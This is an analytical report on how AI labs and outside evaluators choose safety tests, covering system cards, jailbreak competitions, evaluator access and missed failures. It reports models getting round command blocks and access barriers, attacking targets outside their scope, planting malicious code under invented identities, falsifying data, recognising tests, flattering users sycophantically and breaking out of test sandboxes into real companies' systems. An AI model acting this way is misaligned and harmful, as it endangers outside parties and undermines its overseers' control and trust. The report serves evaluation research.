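| Developer | Category | Extent | Experts, human trials and outside groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry | At least 7 tests, 16 pages | Expert red-teaming; crop exercise with five pairs of experts, 16 hours |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity | 9 tests, 14 pages | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours; 10a Labs |
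| Anthropic | Automated AI research | 3 in-house measures, 9 pages | METR, 10 business days |
| Anthropic | Manipulation | 1 test, 2 pages | Simulated targets |
| Anthropic | Everyday harms | 9 tests, 18 pages | Company's standard tests |
| Anthropic | Alignment | 15 tests, 49 pages | One incident reported by an outside partner |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | 2 benchmarks | Experts tested the model on a browser and an operating system |
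| OpenAI | Everyday harms | 7 tests | Some prompts from human red-teamers |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 5 tests | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks |
| OpenAI | Alignment | 8 in-house tests | AISI; Apollo Research, three days |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 12 pages | Independent outside testing |
| Google DeepMind | Cybersecurity | 7 pages | Independent outside testing |
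| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | 15 pages | Independent outside testing |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of control | 27 pages, then a separate alignment assessment | No separate heading for outside testing |

### Which categories get people

In Anthropic's card, biology has the most elaborate testing involving people. Specialists attack the model, biologists work with it for two days, and one automated test compares it with skilled human participants. People also test the model on cybersecurity, but mostly as attackers trying to break the safeguards, with no comparison group working unaided.

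Most testing for everyday harms is automated. OpenAI builds its main test set from difficult conversations with real users, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. It also has simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI can repeat these tests as often as it wants.

That division of labour seems reasonable, because a company can learn from real conversations which everyday harms to test next, but testers have to ask experts or set up an exercise to decide what to test for biological weapons.

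Tests for manipulation may need human participants but don't always include them. In Anthropic's test, an AI agent runs a simulated influence campaign. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated. Repeating the test won't resolve this. A trial with human targets might, but it would be slower and would need careful ethical limits.

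Google DeepMind devotes 15 pages to manipulation, more than to either weapons or hacking, and Anthropic devotes two. This difference fits the companies' frameworks fairly well, since Google DeepMind's framework lists manipulation and Anthropic's four threat models don't include it. But Google DeepMind's later section on misuse safeguards has headings only for weapons and cybersecurity.

### Alignment gets the most space

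Alignment takes up 49 of the 122 pages that Anthropic devotes to dangerous abilities, safeguards and behaviour, or about 40%. Biology and chemistry take up 13%. A weapons test has a fairly narrow target, while a model can misbehave in many ways. Anthropic tests separately for behaviours such as lying, hiding reasoning and carrying out secret side tasks.

Machines run most of these tests. OpenAI's are good examples because it explains how several of them work:

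- A second AI model has just blocked one of the model's commands. The test records whether the model tries to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.
- The model meets a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
- The model gets one of the hardest ExploitGym hacking problems, with an easier prize planted in nearby infrastructure that it has no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3%.

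The improvement is more believable because OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and barriers after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them.

OpenAI developed the planted-prize test after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI designed its own test of Astra around recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. According to Mowshowitz's list of its contents, Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model publishes harmful material to public package registries, from which programmers download shared code. Much of the newest behaviour testing therefore seems to follow incidents, regardless of the severity criteria or thresholds in a company's framework. An incident is a good reason to add a test because it proves that the behaviour can happen, but a team that adds tests only after incidents will be unprepared for new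 kinds of failure.

AISI's results also depended heavily on the situation it chose to test. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Its methods included inventing identities and making honest contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

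OpenAI warns against concluding from the planted-prize result alone that Astra stays within its limits during hacking tests, because that test covers just two planted services. AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation and might behave better if it thought the targets were real. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

### How much a good alignment score proves

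Testers of dangerous abilities can often compare a model with human experts or a threshold, but most of OpenAI's alignment results compare Astra with the previous model, Sol. In the largest test, OpenAI simulated deployment on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. That is a clear improvement, but it is harder to say how many flags would be too many.

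The monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 runs without such a flag are consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000. That limit is useful for ruling out common misbehaviour, but much less useful for a model that agents across a company use for millions of tasks. The monitor could also have missed something.

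Apollo had three days with Astra, and its results show why large samples matter even when time is short. In one of its six environments, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Apollo, one of two outside groups that tested alignment for OpenAI, didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. This was because the testing period was short and Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

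Companies also find problems by monitoring ordinary use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1 and caught very rare cases of the model starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such cases and the model's attempts to work round safety classifiers appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An audit of 4,100 sessions would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 sessions. Monitoring should therefore be counted as part of the effort, even though it isn't a test in the usual sense.

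### Tests that developers dropped

OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, explaining that recent models had saturated both. Its current tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and may soon be saturated too. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%. It scored 99.99% on related tests in which users try to override a developer's instructions.

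Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, gave OpenAI a harder test. Over 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's own test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. The two tests use different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gray Swan's attacks still succeed often enough for its test to be informative.

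OpenAI sometimes keeps a test that is becoming less useful. It thinks HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, is approaching the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. It still reports the scores for completeness, but recommends a newer version for measuring progress. Keeping an old automated test takes little time or money and lets readers follow a trend, so there is much less reason to drop one than to drop an expert trial.

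### Results borrowed from another model

A developer can also save effort by relying on tests of a different model. In July 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and reported that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Sonnet 5 as its most capable Sonnet model but not an advance over its larger models.

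This reasoning is fairly safe for dangerous abilities. If a stronger model can't plan a pathogen's release, a weaker one from the same company probably can't either. (A model with special training in biology could be an exception.)

Capability is a poor guide to behaviour, as Anthropic's results show. On its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, but better than both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 was less capable, yet both behaved worse than Opus 5, so nobody could have predicted the order from capability alone. Anthropic was therefore right to give Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 their own alignment tests. Sonnet 5's alignment risk was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

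Borrowed results can also go out of date. Within weeks of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of alignment risk from very low to low because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A conclusion about Opus 5 that relied on Fable 5's rating would need rechecking.

The February 2026 risk report similarly relies on one model. Anthropic chose Opus 4.6 as the main model for all four threat models, adding Sonnet 4 for known weapons. Three of the 45 pages on sabotage deal with other models, and these include separate alignment assessments of two unusual variants: a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less and a version of Sonnet 4.5 for government. Assessing these variants separately is sensible because further training can change how a model behaves. An expert quoted by Fortune made the same point when criticising Google for not publishing results for versions trained for coding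 or cybersecurity.

According to Fortune, OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model". That is a reasonable argument for skipping an expensive weapons trial, but not for publishing no safety report at all, because a weaker model can still behave worse than a stronger one, and millions of people may use it.

### Anthropic's biology tests in 2025 and 2026

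The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven companies' published tests and lists Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4. Comparing that list with the tests for Mythos 5.1, 16 months later, shows how Anthropic's priorities have changed.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 16 | 16 |
| Tests | 10 | At least 7 |
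| Tests with people | Trial of planning to acquire a weapon; two sets of expert red-teaming | Expert red-teaming; crop exercise |
| Automated tests kept | Long virology tasks; virology questions with images; DNA-screening evasion | The same three |
| Other automated tests | Weapons knowledge; part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions; creative biology; short computing tasks | RNA modelling and design; predicting which altered virus shells will package DNA |

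Anthropic used the same number of pages for a different set of tests. In the newer card, eight pages cover automated tests of whether the model could help a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon, and three cover automated tests of whether it could help an amateur make a known one. This fits Anthropic's decision to treat its strongest models as already able to help amateurs, which leaves open whether they could help with novel weapons.

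The human exercises have grown, too. If every participant used the full 16 hours, these team exercises took 192 person-hours in June 2026, 160 in September and 512 in November. The June figure excludes that month's separate weapons-planning and chemistry trials, so total human effort may have risen less steeply.

More effort has produced more detailed evidence but no clear pass mark. In November, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth one said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the bacteriophage work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new or important.

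Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what feasibility score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. Anthropic could easily address the first point by saying before the next exercise what score would worry it, and could still set that figure aside if the graders found something unexpected.

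### Why pages and tests are poor measures of effort

Anthropic's September card has two pages on human-run biology tests, covering the expert red-teaming and the crop exercise, which took about 160 hours of participants' time alone. The RNA comparison fills five pages, even though Anthropic reuses the human results each time, because this computer-run test has more to plot.

Page counts also don't match a company's own view of risk. In February, Anthropic gave novel weapons the highest rating of its four threat models but covered them in seven pages, while sabotage had a lower rating and took up 45. Arguing that a model has no hidden goals requires many separate pieces of evidence, so it takes longer to write up even if the risk is small.

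By August, the section on misalignment had grown to at least 67 pages. Anthropic spends about 12 of them on whether the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered, and about two on whether its threat modelling is sufficient. The second question deserves more attention than its page count suggests, because if the threat model is wrong, all the other tests can miss the danger.

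Total length is no better as a guide. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June card, gives the card's length as 319 pages, but skips over much of it because it closely resembled the previous three cards. The September card is about a third shorter, which could mean fewer tests, tighter writing or less repetition.

Companies also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI revised its Astra card several times in September, correcting medical scores from a misconfigured test and adding warnings about how much its alignment results could prove. Anthropic updated its June card two days after release to credit the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to a virology test, so anyone who counted outside groups on the first day would have missed one.

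A more useful card would list the hours that staff, experts and outside testers spent on each category, and the computing used. These totals needn't reveal anything dangerous. Companies would have some freedom in how they counted, but readers could at least see whether 49 pages on alignment took more work than 16 on biology.

### What companies leave out

System cards rarely explain why a company chose one test over another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is a partial exception. The company looked for scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and estimated the harm using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists. It calls the estimates highly uncertain but says they can help it prioritise scenarios. In practice, this means ranking them by expected harm.

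Some information is too sensitive to publish, especially about weapons and working jailbreaks, and the public version of Anthropic's August risk report is redacted. Developers may also leave out tests that found nothing because they don't think them worth reporting. Readers can't estimate how many, because they can't tell an unreported test from one that was never run.

A missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests, either. By April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, though it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' abilities and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google said it had tested the model before release and that documents were coming. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages, so the company now reports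 much more. It has probably expanded its testing too, but the page counts can't show by how much.

Outside testing can be just as hard to judge. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that outsiders received an early version and tested where the model refuses, with a focus on catastrophic risk. It does not name the testers or say how long they worked, so readers cannot judge how thorough the testing was.

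The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, independently compared what companies reported about biology and chemistry tests on publicly available models. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Opus 4 as highly detailed, with results from people and other AI models for comparison. It rated Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and found no reported tests for DeepSeek's R1.

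But the comparison dates from July 2025 and covers only what companies publish. A developer that tests carefully in private has the same blank entry as one that doesn't test. A long list of tests also earns credit even if half of them are saturated. Someone outside the company needs access to the model to check the tests themselves.

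## How do outside evaluators choose what to test?

Outside evaluators with access to a model rarely have to cover every harm, because the developer has already tested for many of them. They have to decide where their time would add most, based on their mandate, their staff's expertise, how much of the system they can access, and what the developer is already testing.

Outside evaluators can sometimes add more by testing a less severe category, because the company has already tested the more severe ones. In the earlier two-category example, the company did best by spending 74 of its 100 hours on category A, worth 10, and 26 on category B, worth 6. After that, an extra hour on either adds only about 0.045. Suppose the company left a third category, C, off its list. C is worth only 2, and testers can search it as quickly as B. An outsider's first hour on C adds 0.2, more than four times as much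 as an extra hour on A or B, and C remains the best choice for about 15 hours.

Outside evaluators may have reason to test behaviours that the company has already tested. Evaluators with different methods may find problems that the company's staff missed, and somebody independent may need to repeat the most important tests just so that other people can trust the results.

### The British and American institutes

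When the British government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

AISI tested both the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the safeguards around the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in six hours. The two results are more worrying together because a jailbreak is more useful to an attacker if the model is a good hacker.

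OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Retesting the fix was probably the most useful thing AISI could have done next, but it didn't have the access to test that version properly. Transformer concluded that the public could only rely on OpenAI's claim, which seems right about the jailbreak, though OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

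AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. AISI will need a harder one to find the limits of models like these.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate includes foreign models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a test that a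 company ranking catastrophic harms would probably skip. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR focuses on whether AI can carry out long technical projects by itself, especially AI research. Some in the field fear that AI could start building more powerful AI without people, and that the speed of development could then be catastrophic (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

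METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, while the figure in March 2025 was about an hour. At that pace, METR would need tasks ten times as long within a year, so much of its effort has to go into building new tests.

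Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that an AI model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too limited:

- A model can cause harm inside the company long before release.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone can't show.
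- Models may recognise that somebody is testing them.

Apollo had run into this last problem during its three days with Astra.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from a developer's safety claims and trying to verify or disprove them. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors cover all 200 places where its staff use a model, but the monitors miss five. An evaluator who checks 60 places at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the five, and one is enough to disprove the claim. Checking a claim this way can be much quicker than waiting for a rare behaviour to appear. But the developer writes the claims, so an evaluator who checks nothing else could miss a danger that the developer never considered.

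### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others test their models before release, and also publishes its own results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and covers nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and five are general risks (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). Gray Swan says it tests for misuse by people, weak safeguards and bad behaviour by agents doing jobs for users.

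Gray Swan can test far more broadly than METR or Apollo because it runs standard tests on many models, whereas they study a few models closely. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models, and its benchmark for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task) covers 20. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

The table shows results for three models released in November 2026. The safeguard columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the reward-hacking column gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

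| Model | Chemical safeguards | Biological safeguards | Reward hacking | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

In all three models, biological safeguards failed more often than chemical ones, and in Astra they failed about twice as often. A red team with little time could reasonably start with biology. But the biological attacks may have been better, and a success rate doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

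Gray Swan gets attacks for its benchmarks from public competitions. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. An attempt is one message, so the chance of success over a whole conversation could be much higher. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

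Only 1,179 participants (26%) broke any model. They averaged 133 successes each, so the competition probably found far fewer than 157,308 separate weaknesses. Some successes may have come from using one technique on many models, which is useful to know about, but others were probably small variations on an attack that had already worked.

### What prizes make people look for

Prizes also affect how competitors spend their time. Suppose a simple attack takes 20 hours and has a 10% chance of winning $5,000, an average of $25 an hour. A more dangerous attack takes 80 hours and has a 2% chance of winning $20,000, an average of $5 an hour. Organisers would have to raise the second prize above $100,000 for the more dangerous attack to pay better per hour.

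Funders have a lot of influence over what outside evaluators attack. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it concentrated on indirect prompt injection, meaning attacks through hidden instructions. This is a sensible choice, because companies increasingly let agents browse the web and act for users. Model developers also have a commercial reason to solve this problem. It may be harder to find sponsors for tests of harms that threaten strangers more than customers.

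Organisers can also influence what competitors attack. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week, which gave competitors a reason to move on from attacks they had already mastered. It also keeps the models anonymous, so competitors can't simply pick the developer with the weakest reputation.

The skills that a competition demands also affect what gets tested. The best performer at tricking chatbots on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. If it can't bring in enough new people, its results will increasingly reflect the habits of a small group of specialists.

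Participants in public competitions only get models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without safeguards. Private competitions can reveal more about what a model could do in the worst case, but the public is less likely to see the results.

### Duplicated work and gaps

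Several groups attack the same safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

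This overlaps with two of Gray Swan's benchmarks, but cost and success rate are different measures. A 3% success rate might deter an attacker who pays $100 for each attempt but not one who pays 10 cents. Some duplication is also worthwhile when the harm is severe, because a mistake in one group's method is more likely to be noticed.

The gaps are more concerning. Gray Swan's nine areas don't include nuclear weapons. Governments are much better placed to do that testing, because a private group couldn't study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, may also be working at the wrong companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-like access, but their models were the two that withstood FAR.AI's test. By the reasoning about category C, an evaluator might find more at a company with weaker safeguards, if that company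 would grant access.

Government institutes coordinate partly through the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published joint advice on automated tests and individual posts on other subjects. France's institute, for example, wrote about what evaluators should prioritise, including which decision a test needs to inform and for whom. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says evaluators can securely share jailbreak methods with other members without making them public. It also recommends publishing margins of error. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% range is 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not mean the rival is better.

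These practices make it easier for one institute to use another's results, but they don't determine which institute tests for what. Politics can also limit an institute's access to models, as when the Trump administration reportedly asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI.

### Who lets the evaluators in

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. This dependence could also affect what evaluators choose to test, since a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

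In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report from September, Huo (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the field's independence. Some doubts concern personal ties. METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. But in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) notes that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said the appointment came after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former AI company employees are well suited to evaluating models.

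Another concern is who pays the evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also chose Accenture, and neither kind of funding would by itself give that choice to someone else.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access.

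OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, including METR and Apollo. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but NPR found that the programme was much narrower than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

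In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, especially because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

These restrictions affect what evaluators can choose to test. Von Arx argues that employees can point out blind spots. An evaluator who hears only from approved staff may therefore never learn which test to run.

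Control over publication may matter even more than a disclosed conflict of interest, because readers can't take account of findings they never see. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. That worry is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of risk.

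The companies and evaluators also discussed a rule that would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it had ten suitable people, the rule would force it to split them into separate teams, and nobody could compare the two companies' systems directly.

### When access stops being a favour

Some laws and codes now make outside evaluation less dependent on companies' goodwill. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But a compliance audit checks whether a company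 has kept to its rules, so it may miss harms those rules leave out.

The US government relies on an officially voluntary arrangement for access to models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that a June executive order called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing this, companies may not feel free to refuse access.

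The government is therefore less likely than METR or Apollo to worry about staying on good terms with a developer, and 30 days is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. A White House official told Curi that the companies understand what the framework requires. However, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, early November 2026) reported that officials would not release details of the framework, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which harms the government's tests cover.

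## Which failures were missed, and would any of the three approaches have caught them?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several failures in enough detail to test the three approaches against them. A fair test uses only what people knew at the time. To count as catching a failure, an approach also has to do more than identify the right subject. For example, Anthropic treated biological weapons as a leading threat throughout the 11 months when its biology classifiers weren't running on some platforms.

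### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

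The update had passed several checks:

- Automated evaluations covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert staff talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

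Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company hadn't asked the testers to look for it, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave the good quantitative results more weight than the testers' unease.

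The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and A/B tests also count those ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers help users. Testers could have used an independent measure, such as asking the model the same question while posing as two users with opposite opinions, then checking whether it agreed with both.

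OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Choosing behaviours by expected harm would probably have put sycophancy on the red-teaming list. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the update seriously harmed one user in a million, it would harm 500 people. An A/B test with 50,000 users would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

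### Users in mental distress

A chatbot's flattery is most dangerous to people who are already unwell. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversations. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but short tests are bad at finding problems that build up over a conversation. If a model handles each message from a distressed user well 99.9% of the time, a test of 300 separate questions has about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong, while a user who sends the model 500 messages has about a 39% chance of getting at least one bad reply. The user's risk is higher if the safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on.

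OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. The subject was already known, though. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a randomised trial. OpenAI also had research under way on emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made it part of the launch process.

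In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. By September 2026, its tests of Astra included long conversations with simulated users on these subjects. Anthropic also tests its models in long conversations on topics such as self-harm. Its models grade the replies, and people check the grading.

A ranking by expected harm should have caught this failure. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users were in serious distress, that would be 500,000 people. If bad replies contributed to serious harm for one in 10,000 of them, that would be 50 people a week, or 2,600 a year. These rates are invented, but even if the yearly total were 100 times smaller, it would still be higher than that of harm B, the earlier example that kills 20 people a year.

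### Hacking tests that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that, during testing, its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

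The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the test environment.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
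|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

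The earliest of these incidents was in April, so Anthropic had the evidence for about three months before anyone looked at it. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the attacks.

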